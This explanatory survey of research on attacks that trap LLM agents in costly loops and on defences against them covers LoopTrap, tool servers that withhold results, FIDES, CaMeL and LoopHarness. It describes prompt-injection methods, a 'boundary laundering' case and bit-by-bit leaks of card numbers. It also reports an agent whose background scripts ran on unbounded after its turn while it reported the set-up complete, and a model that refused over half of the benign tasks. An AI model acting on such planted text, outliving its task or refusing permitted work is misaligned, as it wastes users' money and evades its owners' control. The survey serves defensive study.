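Caching lowers the cost of rereading, because many providers charge less for text that the model has already processed at the start of an earlier request. In the ten-round example, the model reads 11,000 tokens for the first time and rereads 54,000. In the 36-round example, it reads 37,000 new tokens and rereads 665,000. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price (an illustrative assumption), the two runs cost the same as 16,400 and 103,500 tokens at full price, so the longer run costs 6.3 times as much.

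A harness can also summarise old text to keep the context short. If it caps the context at 11,000 tokens, the size reached in round ten, the agent reads at most 351,000 tokens over 36 rounds, 5.4 times as many as in ten rounds. Writing the summaries uses additional tokens. A summary may also leave out a finished step, which the agent might then repeat.

### Text that makes finished work look unfinished

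Xu and colleagues tested whether planted text could prolong an agent's work. They used 60 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. They wrote ten kinds of text that an agent might come across during these tasks, none of which asked for anything plainly harmful. The table shows how many times more steps an agent took on average after reading each kind.

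| Target of the text | What the text tells the agent | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of progress | It has covered too little of the topic | 2.51× |
| Sense of progress | Further phases of work remain | 2.11× |
| Sense of progress | The task is almost complete | 2.42× |
| Biases in judgement | A system rule requires more checking | 2.56× |
| Biases in judgement | Stopping would waste the work so far | 2.55× |
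| Biases in judgement | Experts consult more sources | 2.23× |
| Structure of the task | Every check needs its own check | 2.12× |
| Structure of the task | Each answer depends on another, in a circle | 1.99× |
| Reward | It is doing well and should keep exploring | 2.71× |
| Reward | Its score is low and more work would raise it | 2.24× |

Praise prolonged the work most. Across all ten texts, the work averaged 2.33 times its normal length. Xu and colleagues' eight agents are eight models in the same harness, and the models responded very differently. In the detailed results, the averages ranged from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o mini, although the paper's text names Gemini 3 Pro as the most resistant and GPT-4o as the least. Some texts had no effect or backfired. The circular dependencies, for example, left GLM-5's step count unchanged and slightly shortened Kimi K2 Thinking's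 work.

The effect also depended on the kind of task. The false system rule increased steps by 3.58 times on questions about technology but only 1.68 times on mathematics, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation and see that it has finished.

Xu and colleagues then built software, also called LoopTrap, that adapts the planted text to the agent and the task. It first gives the agent four easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, each with and without planted text, to find which kind of text prolongs the agent's work. Another model then writes a text for the actual task. If that text fails, LoopTrap revises it using a log of the agent's run.

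In one example, the user asked which two capitals in a group of South-East Asian countries are furthest apart. After reading a generic text saying that the agent had covered too little, GPT-4o took only seven steps, one more than usual. The tailored text divided the question into phases and included a check against several sources. With that text, GPT-4o took 24 steps, 17 of which it spent looking for a table of distances on six websites. It gave the same answer both times, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

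LoopTrap multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 at most. It at least doubled the steps in 86.3% of combinations of agent and task, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed text. A model's resistance to fixed texts was a poor guide to its resistance to tailored ones. Fixed texts multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 1.74 and tailored texts by 4.31, while the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 1.95 and 2.49.

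The success rate assumes an attacker who can try repeatedly. LoopTrap had 20 episodes for each combination, with up to three attempts in each, and an episode counted as a success if one attempt worked. LoopTrap also needs the log of each failed attempt, but in the scenario that Xu and colleagues describe, the attacker can't watch the agent work, so a real attacker would have to practise on a copy of it. The tools were simulated, and the models date from 2024 to early 2026, so newer products may respond differently. The increase of 3.57 times doesn't show the "unbounded" computation that Xu and colleagues describe as the danger.

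They also report that token use rose by 3.93 times, far less than the 10.8 times in the worked example. But for every model and method they compared, the increase in tokens is 1.10 times the increase in steps, to within rounding. Separate measurements would be unlikely to match so closely, so the token figure is probably an estimate based on the steps. If so, it can't show how fast the bill for an append loop grows.

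### A tool that withholds its answer

An attacker who runs a tool can prolong the work without misleading the model about whether the task is finished. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered Model Context Protocol servers to withhold the result of a tool call. When the agent calls the tool, the server replies that this was only one part of a procedure and requests the next part. Every call has to include a very long list, and if the agent shortens it, the server requests another try. After a set number of valid calls, the server returns the real result and the agent answers the user.

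In this attack, the model is right that the task is incomplete, because it doesn't have the result yet, so neither better judgement of completion nor a separate test for it would help. To stop, the agent would have to notice that the procedure is unreasonable or give up on the tool.

Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 464 queries from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL. Their headline figure, an increase of up to 658 times in tokens per query, comes from Mistral Large on BFCL. That model wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query with the altered servers and 87 with the unaltered ones. The multiple is so large mainly because these queries normally need very little text. Seed-32B wrote more under attack on ToolBench, 85,037 tokens, but it normally wrote 1,298, so its output grew by only 66 times, the smallest increase in the study.

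The figure of 658 holds under fairly narrow conditions. The attacker controls the tool server, the user makes a single request that needs only one tool, and the agent runs in an emulator with fixed tool results. The figure also measures the tokens the model writes, not the money the user pays. The number of tokens the model reads could grow considerably too, though Zhou and colleagues treat this growth as secondary. If Mistral Large wrote its 57,000 tokens over six calls and the harness kept them all in the context, the formula above implies the model would also read about 200,000 tokens of its own earlier calls before giving the answer.

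With Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench, the attack prolonged the work and still led to a correct answer in 96.2% of queries, compared with 98.1% correct answers with honest servers. Checking only the final answer would therefore miss the attack. Other users of the same computer may notice it first. The long contexts took up between 35% and 74% of the graphics memory set aside for contexts, which slowed another workload to about half its normal speed.

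This is a loop between one model and a tool. The server can be ordinary code that counts calls and checks lists. Unlike Unit 42's hostile server, it doesn't need the sampling feature to consume the user's quota.

### Loops without a working limit

Programmers can mistakenly leave a loop without a limit. The widely used agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK all let developers set a maximum number of steps or turns. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for projects where such limits were missing or didn't work. They call the problem an "infinite agentic loop", a path that can return repeatedly to a model, a tool or an agent with nothing reliable to end it.

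Their software reads a project's code without running it. It draws a graph of how the program calls models, tools and agents, finds the cycles in the graph, and checks whether a limit covers each cycle. A condition that depends on the model's own output doesn't count as a limit. In one project, for example, the program would stop calling a model only when the model's output contained no web search requests, and it added every request to the context.

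Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 Python projects. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and a language model removed those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six (8.1%) were false alarms, mostly because the software missed an existing limit.

It is harder to know how many failures the software missed. Hou and colleagues found seven missed failures by checking 239 places that two other methods had flagged, but all three methods may have missed others. The results also vary between runs because the language model doesn't always remove the same candidates. Two repeat runs found 64 and 60 of the 68 failures.

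The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. The true rate may be higher, because this counts only the missing limits that the software found and the researchers could confirm. The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, which doesn't show that any of the loops has run away in practice. An attacker, or a user by accident, might trigger a runaway loop with an ordinary document or request that causes repeated errors.

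Most of the 68 failures don't clearly involve more than one model. In 17 of them, the program retries after an error without a limit, and in 16 it keeps carrying out tool calls. But 14 failures, in 13 projects, are conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

### Two agents that keep each other talking

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) produced such a conversation between two deployed agents. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a small group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, could run commands, and talked with people and each other on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it too.

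A person who owned neither agent tried four times to start a loop. First, they asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes and stopped. They then asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and watch that same file, so that every check would create another change. Ash avoided this loop by starting two scripts in the background, and reported the set-up complete. But the scripts had no stop condition and kept running after Ash's turn ended.

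On the third attempt, the person asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for messages from a second copy of itself, but resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

The fourth attempt worked. The person told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The two exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens before the owner stepped in. They designed a procedure for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job that would check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

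The loop depended on a return path, since Ash would have had nothing to answer without replies. It needed two agents but not two different models, as Ash and Flux both ran Kimi K2.5. It also needed very little deception, because each agent did what it had been told. The failure was that both accepted an open-ended task from someone with no authority to give it.

The loop used only 60,000 tokens in nine days. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Mistral Large wrote nearly as many for an average BFCL query. A loop this slow is cheap to run but hard to notice, because it uses fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. The researchers started the loop on purpose, so the nine days don't show how long an ordinary owner would take to stop one.

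### Limits on steps, money and time

Ordinary code can easily enforce a limit on steps, and planted text cannot override it. But the limit has to allow for the longest legitimate task. In the simulated jury, discussions among GPT-4o agents lasted between 44 and 64 turns on average, depending on the instructions. A limit of 50 would have cut off many normal discussions. Discussions rarely reached the actual limit of 150, but an attacker could more than double the length of a typical discussion before reaching it.

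The harness in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) limits the number of turns an agent has for a long task. It tells the agent the limit and advises it to combine commands and skip unnecessary steps. Any part the agent hasn't finished by the last turn fails. An agent that knows the limit can plan for it, but it may skip a check that would have found a mistake. The harness used by ToolTurns asks for a final answer at the limit, which preserves some of the work, although the user should be told that the agent ran out of steps.

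A limit on steps does not reliably limit spending. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model could write up to 16,384 tokens in one reply, so even six calls could add up to nearly 100,000. A limit on tokens or money controls the cost more directly. When Zhou and colleagues limited both tokens and tool calls, the attack still succeeded in most cases by using as much of the allowance as possible. But the limits kept down the cost of each query, which may be all the owner needs.

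An attacker can also exploit a spending limit. If all of a company's agents share a daily budget, one agent trapped in a loop can spend it all and leave the rest unable to work. Separate budgets for each request or user limit the damage, but someone has to decide how large each budget should be.

Time limits catch an agent that is waiting or working slowly, which a step limit may miss. They are also hard to set. The benchmark for long tasks allows the agent 30 minutes for each existing task it reuses. Of 631 sampled tasks that already had a time limit, 30 minutes was longer than the original limit for 477 and shorter for 66. When a time limit ends an agent's run, its background processes may also keep running, as Ash's scripts did. The harness would have to track everything the agent starts and stop that too.

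### Noticing repetition and asking a person

A harness could stop an agent that makes the same call with the same parameters several times. This would catch simple faults but probably not these attacks. GPT-4o varied its searches while it looked for the table of distances, Zhou and colleagues' server asks for a new part number each time, and Ash and Flux were producing new work. A strict check could also stop an agent with a good reason to repeat itself, such as one waiting for a long calculation to finish.

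The simulated jury uses a better signal, because it compares votes and ignores the jurors' arguments. Other agents could compare their current answer with earlier ones. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was asked to find a baseball statistic. It found the number by the second step, but planted text made it check the records of individual games, and it gave the same number at the tenth step. A rule to stop when the answer stays the same for several rounds would have saved most of that work. The rule would also stop the agent too early when a user wants a thorough check, and it can't help when a tool withholds the answer.

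Zhou and colleagues tried to detect the altered servers' attack with two safety models that read the whole run, and by asking the agent's own model to monitor itself. Each flagged the attack less than 3% of the time. The safety models look for harmful content, which a long list of numbers doesn't contain.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. This seems promising for detecting their own attack, where the smallest average increase was 66 times. An increase of 3.57 times is harder to spot, since two harmless questions can easily differ by that much.

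Xu and colleagues propose a separate module that compares the agent's progress with fixed criteria before letting it continue, but they haven't tested it. The module would need to avoid reading the planted text. A judge that reads the last few messages of a conversation, as in SPASM, might also be misled by them.

A person can judge whether more work is worth its cost, which a counter can't do. But requiring approval for every step has the same drawbacks here as with ServiceNow's agents and sampling requests. Asking for approval only when a task has used, say, twice its expected budget is more practical. The person then needs to see what the extra steps achieved, because an agent under attack can accurately report that it is still checking sources.

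People can also mistake an exchange that a user is prompting for a loop that agents sustain on their own. Shapira and colleagues designed their experiment after an earlier incident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut down Flux. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

### When each agent has a limit but the pair has none

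Suppose two agents may each take at most 20 steps for every message they receive. The first agent takes three steps to answer a message, and the second takes two to reply. Both start counting from zero when the next message arrives, so the conversation can go on forever without either agent exceeding its limit.

Scheduled work creates the same gap for a single agent. By default, OpenClaw starts a new turn every 30 minutes so the agent can check for anything that needs attention. An agent with an unfinished task in its notes could resume it 48 times a day, each time with a fresh allowance.

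Limits can also multiply. If a main agent can delegate 20 times and its helper can take 20 steps on each task, the helper can take 400 steps in total. If that helper has a helper with the same limits, the second helper can take 8,000. Hou and colleagues describe an evaluator that keeps sending work back to an agent. A limit on the agent's turns ends each attempt but doesn't restrict the number of attempts.

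A limit that never resets during a task avoids this. In *POIROT* (2026), where agents discuss which of them caused an error, each agent may call its model eight times before it has to vote. Twelve agents can still make 96 calls between them, but the discussion has to end. The total number of turns also affects how many tokens the agents read. Two agents with 18 turns each can take 36 turns in a shared conversation. With the starting size and growth from the earlier example, they would read 702,000 tokens, while a single agent taking 18 turns would read 189,000.

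A company can instead give the whole request one budget, shared by every agent working on it. The count has to be stored where the agents can't edit it, and it has to follow the request through messages, delegated tasks and scheduled jobs. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks do this by default and warn developers about any cycle that no limit covers. But one slow helper can use up the budget before the others start, so the main agent may need to reserve some for finishing the task.

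This is harder when the agents belong to different companies, as in Unit 42's tests with Agent2Agent. Neither company can enforce a limit on the other or trust the other's count. Each can still limit what its own agent spends on any one partner in a day, across all conversations. A hostile partner could start again under a new name, so each company also needs a limit on its total spending with outside agents.

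## Tracking untrusted text through a loop

In information-flow control, software labels text and keeps the labels attached as models read it, rewrite it and pass it between agents. The software checks the labels before an agent acts. This check doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so it can stop planted text that looks like ordinary work.

### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives data two labels. The trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and the secrecy label records who may read it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret.

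When a program combines data, the result takes the more restrictive trust label and the more restrictive secrecy label. A summary of a trusted memo and an untrusted web page is untrusted. Secrecy labels can also list the permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its context, because it is hard to tell which parts influenced the answer. This is cautious, since the output counts as untrusted even if the model ignored the web page.

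FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it. Another lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails for their manager, and one email contains an instruction to send private mail to an attacker. The first policy blocks any email the agent tries to send after reading that instruction. The second still lets the attacker corrupt the summary but keeps the private mail from reaching the attacker.

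### How one web page can block a whole loop

For a loop that uses the append rule, let $L_t$ be the label of the context at step $t$, $\ell_t$ the label of the new text, and $\sqcup$ the operation that picks the more restrictive label. Then

$$L_{t+1} = L_t \sqcup \ell_t.$$

This operation can never make a label less restrictive. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, every later context is untrusted, and the policy blocks even the message the user asked the agent to send to the manager.

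Switching to the replace rule doesn't help, because the model's output carries the old label into the next context. The label also remains when a length limit pushes the email out of the context, because the model wrote the remaining text after reading the email.

With several models, the labels travel around the loop. In the example from the first section, model A reads the web and model B opens customer files:

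| Step | Label of A's context | Label of B's context |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| A reads a web page | Untrusted, public | Trusted, public |
| B reads A's summary | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| B opens a customer file | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, secret |
| A reads B's next request | Untrusted, secret | Untrusted, secret |

The policies now prevent the theft, because A can't send a secret request to an outside server. But A can't fetch any other page for this task either, and B can't edit a customer's record. A could have kept browsing if B's text had never returned to it.

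A harness can clear the labels by restarting with an empty context, if it carries over nothing untrusted. The loop then loses the information from the web page, which may have been the reason for reading the page.

### Hidden variables and restricted questions

FIDES is instead designed to keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context. Ordinary code, called the planner, runs the loop. For each message it receives, the planner queries the model, calls a tool, or finishes with an answer. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, the planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and the planner fills in the value just before the call runs.

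For example, a user might ask the model to send their three latest emails to a colleague as a chat message. The model calls the email tool, receives a variable name instead of the text, and passes that name to the messaging tool. The choice of tool and recipient came from the user, so both are trusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

Summarizing the emails is harder because a model has to read them. FIDES uses a second model, following the dual-model pattern that Simon Willison described in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but doesn't read untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. In FIDES, the quarantined model's answer goes into another hidden variable. SearchGPT's answer, by contrast, became part of the conversation that ChatGPT read.

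Sometimes the next step depends on what the text contains. A user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planning model can send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, here yes or no. Software restricts the output to those answers, so a malicious email can turn a "no" into a "yes" but can't add an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting details into a hidden variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar.

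FIDES includes the type of answer in the label. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an action but block free text from the same email.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, each with its own planted attacks. They compared it with a basic planner that adds every tool result to the context. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, FIDES reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 21 by hiding text. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either system.

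These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly. In some of these cases, an attack changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking a secret. The policies allow such changes, so a user could still receive a false summary.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The averages give equal weight to each setting.

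| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

On Slack, a workplace chat service, the basic planner's completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20% because the spreading label blocked so much useful work. FIDES recovered some of that loss, but its average completion rate was still 34 percentage points below the unprotected planner's. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the basic planner with checks. Many travel tools were allowed to run even after the planner had read untrusted text, so hiding the text gained little, and GPT-4o often misused the variables.

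A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, helped FIDES complete 68% of travel tasks and raised its average lead over the basic planner with checks from 8 to 16 points. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3% for FIDES with o1, but they measured this with the checks turned off, so it includes the loss from working with variables but not from tasks that the policies block.

Some blocked tasks were supposed to fail. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. An attacker's file would lead to the same steps, and a forged bill would get the same labels as a genuine one.

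The perfect security result depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a field they had overlooked. A company would have to find every place where outsiders can write. The researchers also left restricted answers out of the tested version because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

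FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning its tools don't copy secret data to places an attacker can see. But the agent's choices can still reveal something about that data. If an agent contacts a law firm only when a confidential contract contains a certain clause, the firm can work out that the clause is there. Preventing this would mean blocking nearly every visible action after the agent reads a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

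### Fifty small answers

A restricted answer carries little information, but a loop can ask for many. A choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so $n$ choices carry at most

$$n \log_2 k$$

bits. One choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, and 50 rounds can carry 100. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, or 27 rounds.

Suppose an agent sorts incoming emails among four departments and each department sends an automatic reply. An attacker sends a series of emails, each telling the quarantined model to pick the department that matches the next two bits of a customer's card number. Every answer is one of the four permitted departments, but the attacker can reconstruct the number from the replies. Tenable's attack on ChatGPT spelled out private data in a similar way, using one web page for each letter.

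The 100 bits are an upper limit. The attack works only if the quarantined model can see both the attacker's email and the card number, encodes the number correctly, and produces choices that the attacker can observe. A designer could block this attack by giving the model the email without the customer's record.

Restricted answers also let an attacker steer the agent, and the number of bits is a poor measure of the harm this can do. Fifty choices between harmless folders may only misfile some emails, but a single answer can leak an email if one of the four options is to forward it to an outside address.

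FIDES's rule for combining types gives two yes-or-no answers together the yes-or-no type, so a context with fifty such answers has the same label as a context with one. A harness could add up the bits and, after 20, say, ask a person to approve further questions. As with step limits, the total would have to carry over to new contexts and cover every agent working on the task, since the attacker keeps what they have already learned.

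### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also uses two models but fixes the plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model.

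Suppose the program reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address from it and sends Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step, because the program is already written, but they can get the quarantined model to return their own address instead of Bob's. The dual-model pattern alone doesn't prevent this. CaMeL's interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, so a policy can block messages to an address from an untrusted source.

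CaMeL gives a stronger guarantee than FIDES about the sequence of actions, because untrusted text can select an existing branch of the program but can't create a new one. If the program repeats a choice among four branches 50 times, an attacker may still control up to 100 bits. FIDES is more flexible, because its model can choose the next step after seeing a restricted answer. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of automated attacks, argues that designs like CaMeL give up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

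CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call. A security team's agent, for example, might analyse an alert at length before discovering that it lacks approval to disconnect a computer. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program for such problems before it runs and sends any failure back to the privileged model for repair. It assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

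### When one CaMeL agent calls another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its protection can fail if the agent passes text to another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the first agent, the orchestrator, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

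The orchestrator's program correctly handled the result as data and did not pass it to the orchestrator's planning model. But it then inserted the summary into an instruction for the third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user, and its planning model added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

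They also prove that the weakness is hard to avoid when ordinary CaMeL agents call each other. If a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can request any sequence of calls the agents support. One case is a loop, in which a parent agent calls a sub-agent, receives an answer containing untrusted text, and uses the answer in its next instruction to the same sub-agent. The sub-agent then receives text it had returned as data as part of an instruction.

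The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The orchestrator can write "send the content to the recipient" and attach the summary as a variable, which the next agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its labels when it passes between agents.

The researchers then divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and defence. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

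| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, however, left little for any defence to stop. Fable 5's low figure may partly reflect refusals, since it turned down 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack.

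*AutoDojo* (2026) points to a similar limit of the benchmark by generating new attacks for the same settings. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without any defence. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, reduced this to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A score of zero against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's structural guarantee is a better reason to use it on a strong model than its score in these tests.

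Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop in task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the program couldn't add a step after an unexpected result. In others, a sub-agent returned data for the wrong period and the program used it anyway. The researchers set no policies on where data could go, so a company that needs such policies might see a larger drop.

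Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers systems in which every agent has a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and loops between equal agents for future work. The current interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets a task's priority to "normal" and changes it to "high" only if an email contains a request to do so. If the email contains no such request, "normal" may keep its trusted label even though the email's content determined the priority.

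### Safe tasks that add up to an unsafe loop

A defence can also lose track of untrusted text between tasks. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, studied agents that work through a queue of tasks without supervision. Common defences reset after every task, so a warning during one task has no effect on the next, even though the attacker's text may remain in the agent's memory or in the queue.

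Small risks add up over many tasks, as they do over many messages from a hostile agent. An independent 5% chance of compromise in each task would become about 51% over 14 tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is unrealistic, because a fixed filter blocks the same text every time. Their main argument concerns attacks spread over several tasks. An attacker might plant harmless-looking pieces one at a time, which become dangerous only once the agent's memory holds them all. If a monitor receives exactly the same input during an attack as during normal work, it will raise an alarm equally often in both cases. This is true almost by definition, but it means that a more capable monitor wouldn't help without other evidence, such as a record of where each piece came from.

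A risk score that fades over time is not enough, because an attacker can wait for it to drop. In one test, a suspicious event set the score to 0.8, and the harness blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. The score kept 70% of its value after each uneventful task. After one such task it was 0.56, and the harness still blocked the sensitive task. After two it was 0.392, and the harness allowed it.

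Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, surrounds an existing defence and keeps several kinds of information for the whole run:

| What it keeps | How it uses it |
|---|---|
| Rejected requests and later approvals | A rejected request can return only with a new approval |
| A risk score | The score stops fading once the agent's run has broken certain rules |
| A log of memories with their trust levels | Software can detect altered entries and unauthorised increases in trust |
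| Recent claims of success and the evidence for them | A false claim can stop the loop |
| Counts of suspicious actions and completed tasks | The loop stops at a limit, and finished tasks don't run again |

Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let $B$ be the permitted number of suspicious irreversible actions, $m$ the most irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, and $\delta$ the smallest chance that a checking model notices a bad action that the rules have allowed. The expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions is then at most

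$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta}.$$

With $B = 3$, $m = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the limit is 8, however long the loop runs. The weak point is $\delta$, because nobody knows how often a checker would detect a new kind of attack.

In the main test, 1,000 attacks of five kinds succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and between 88.4% and 97.6% of the time against simpler systems. When there was no attack, LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks, about the same as an agent without any defence. Each kind of attack broke a rule that a particular component enforces, and removing that component raised the attack's success rate to at least 96%. The test therefore shows that the components work as designed, but it provides little evidence about attacks the designers didn't foresee.

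A second test used attacks with more visible signs, such as a forged source, on tasks the researchers hadn't used for tuning. The attacks succeeded in 6.2% of ten-task runs with the existing defence alone and in none with LoopHarness. The 6.2% rate didn't rise when the runs grew to twenty tasks, although it would have if each task added an independent risk. The researchers used one set of models and ran each test once, and the inner defence was neither FIDES nor CaMeL.

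When a risk score never fades, attackers can also disrupt work just by setting off the alarm. In a test where the attacker tried only to do this, LoopHarness did not complete the full list of tasks in any run. LoopHarness has no procedure for a person to investigate and clear the alarm, and a company would need one before relying on it.

### Files, outside agents and memories

Information-flow control can keep tracking untrusted text from one task to the next. In FIDES's formal design, stored data has labels too, and text that a tool reads back takes the label of the store. This works only if every program that uses the store keeps the labels. An ordinary text file has no place for them, so if one agent saves a summary of a web page in a project folder, another agent may load it as the developer's own notes.

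A harness can treat every unlabelled file as untrusted, which is safe but may block most work in a folder full of old files. It can also store the labels in a separate database, but the label is lost when a person copies a paragraph into a new file. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are especially awkward because they are useless to an agent that can't trust them. Like protected settings files, they need a rule about who may write to them, since labelling them when the agent reads them is too late.

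Another company's agent may discard labels or invent them. The sender has to check secrecy before the data leaves, because it can't control what the other company does with the data. For incoming text, the receiver can't rely on a label from the outside agent. LoopHarness rejects work labeled with more trust than its channel can support, and a similar rule would suit messages between companies. An agent's description of its skills also needs a label. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but the owner of an outside agent writes that agent's description.

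Stored memories need labels too. If the memory that Tenable planted in ChatGPT had kept an untrusted label, adding it to the system prompt would have made every new conversation untrusted from the start. To avoid this, a harness could keep untrusted memories in hidden variables, or ask the user to confirm each one before treating it as trusted.

LoopHarness checks its memory log before every round and returns only trusted entries to the agent. One set of attacks altered a stored policy after a simulated crash. These attacks succeeded 96% of the time without the memory component and never with it. But the log protects a label only after the harness has assigned it. If the harness wrongly marks an agent's summary of a malicious page as trusted, the log will preserve the mistake. LoopHarness reduces this risk by not returning routine summaries to the agent, but the agent then loses notes that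 might have helped with the next task.
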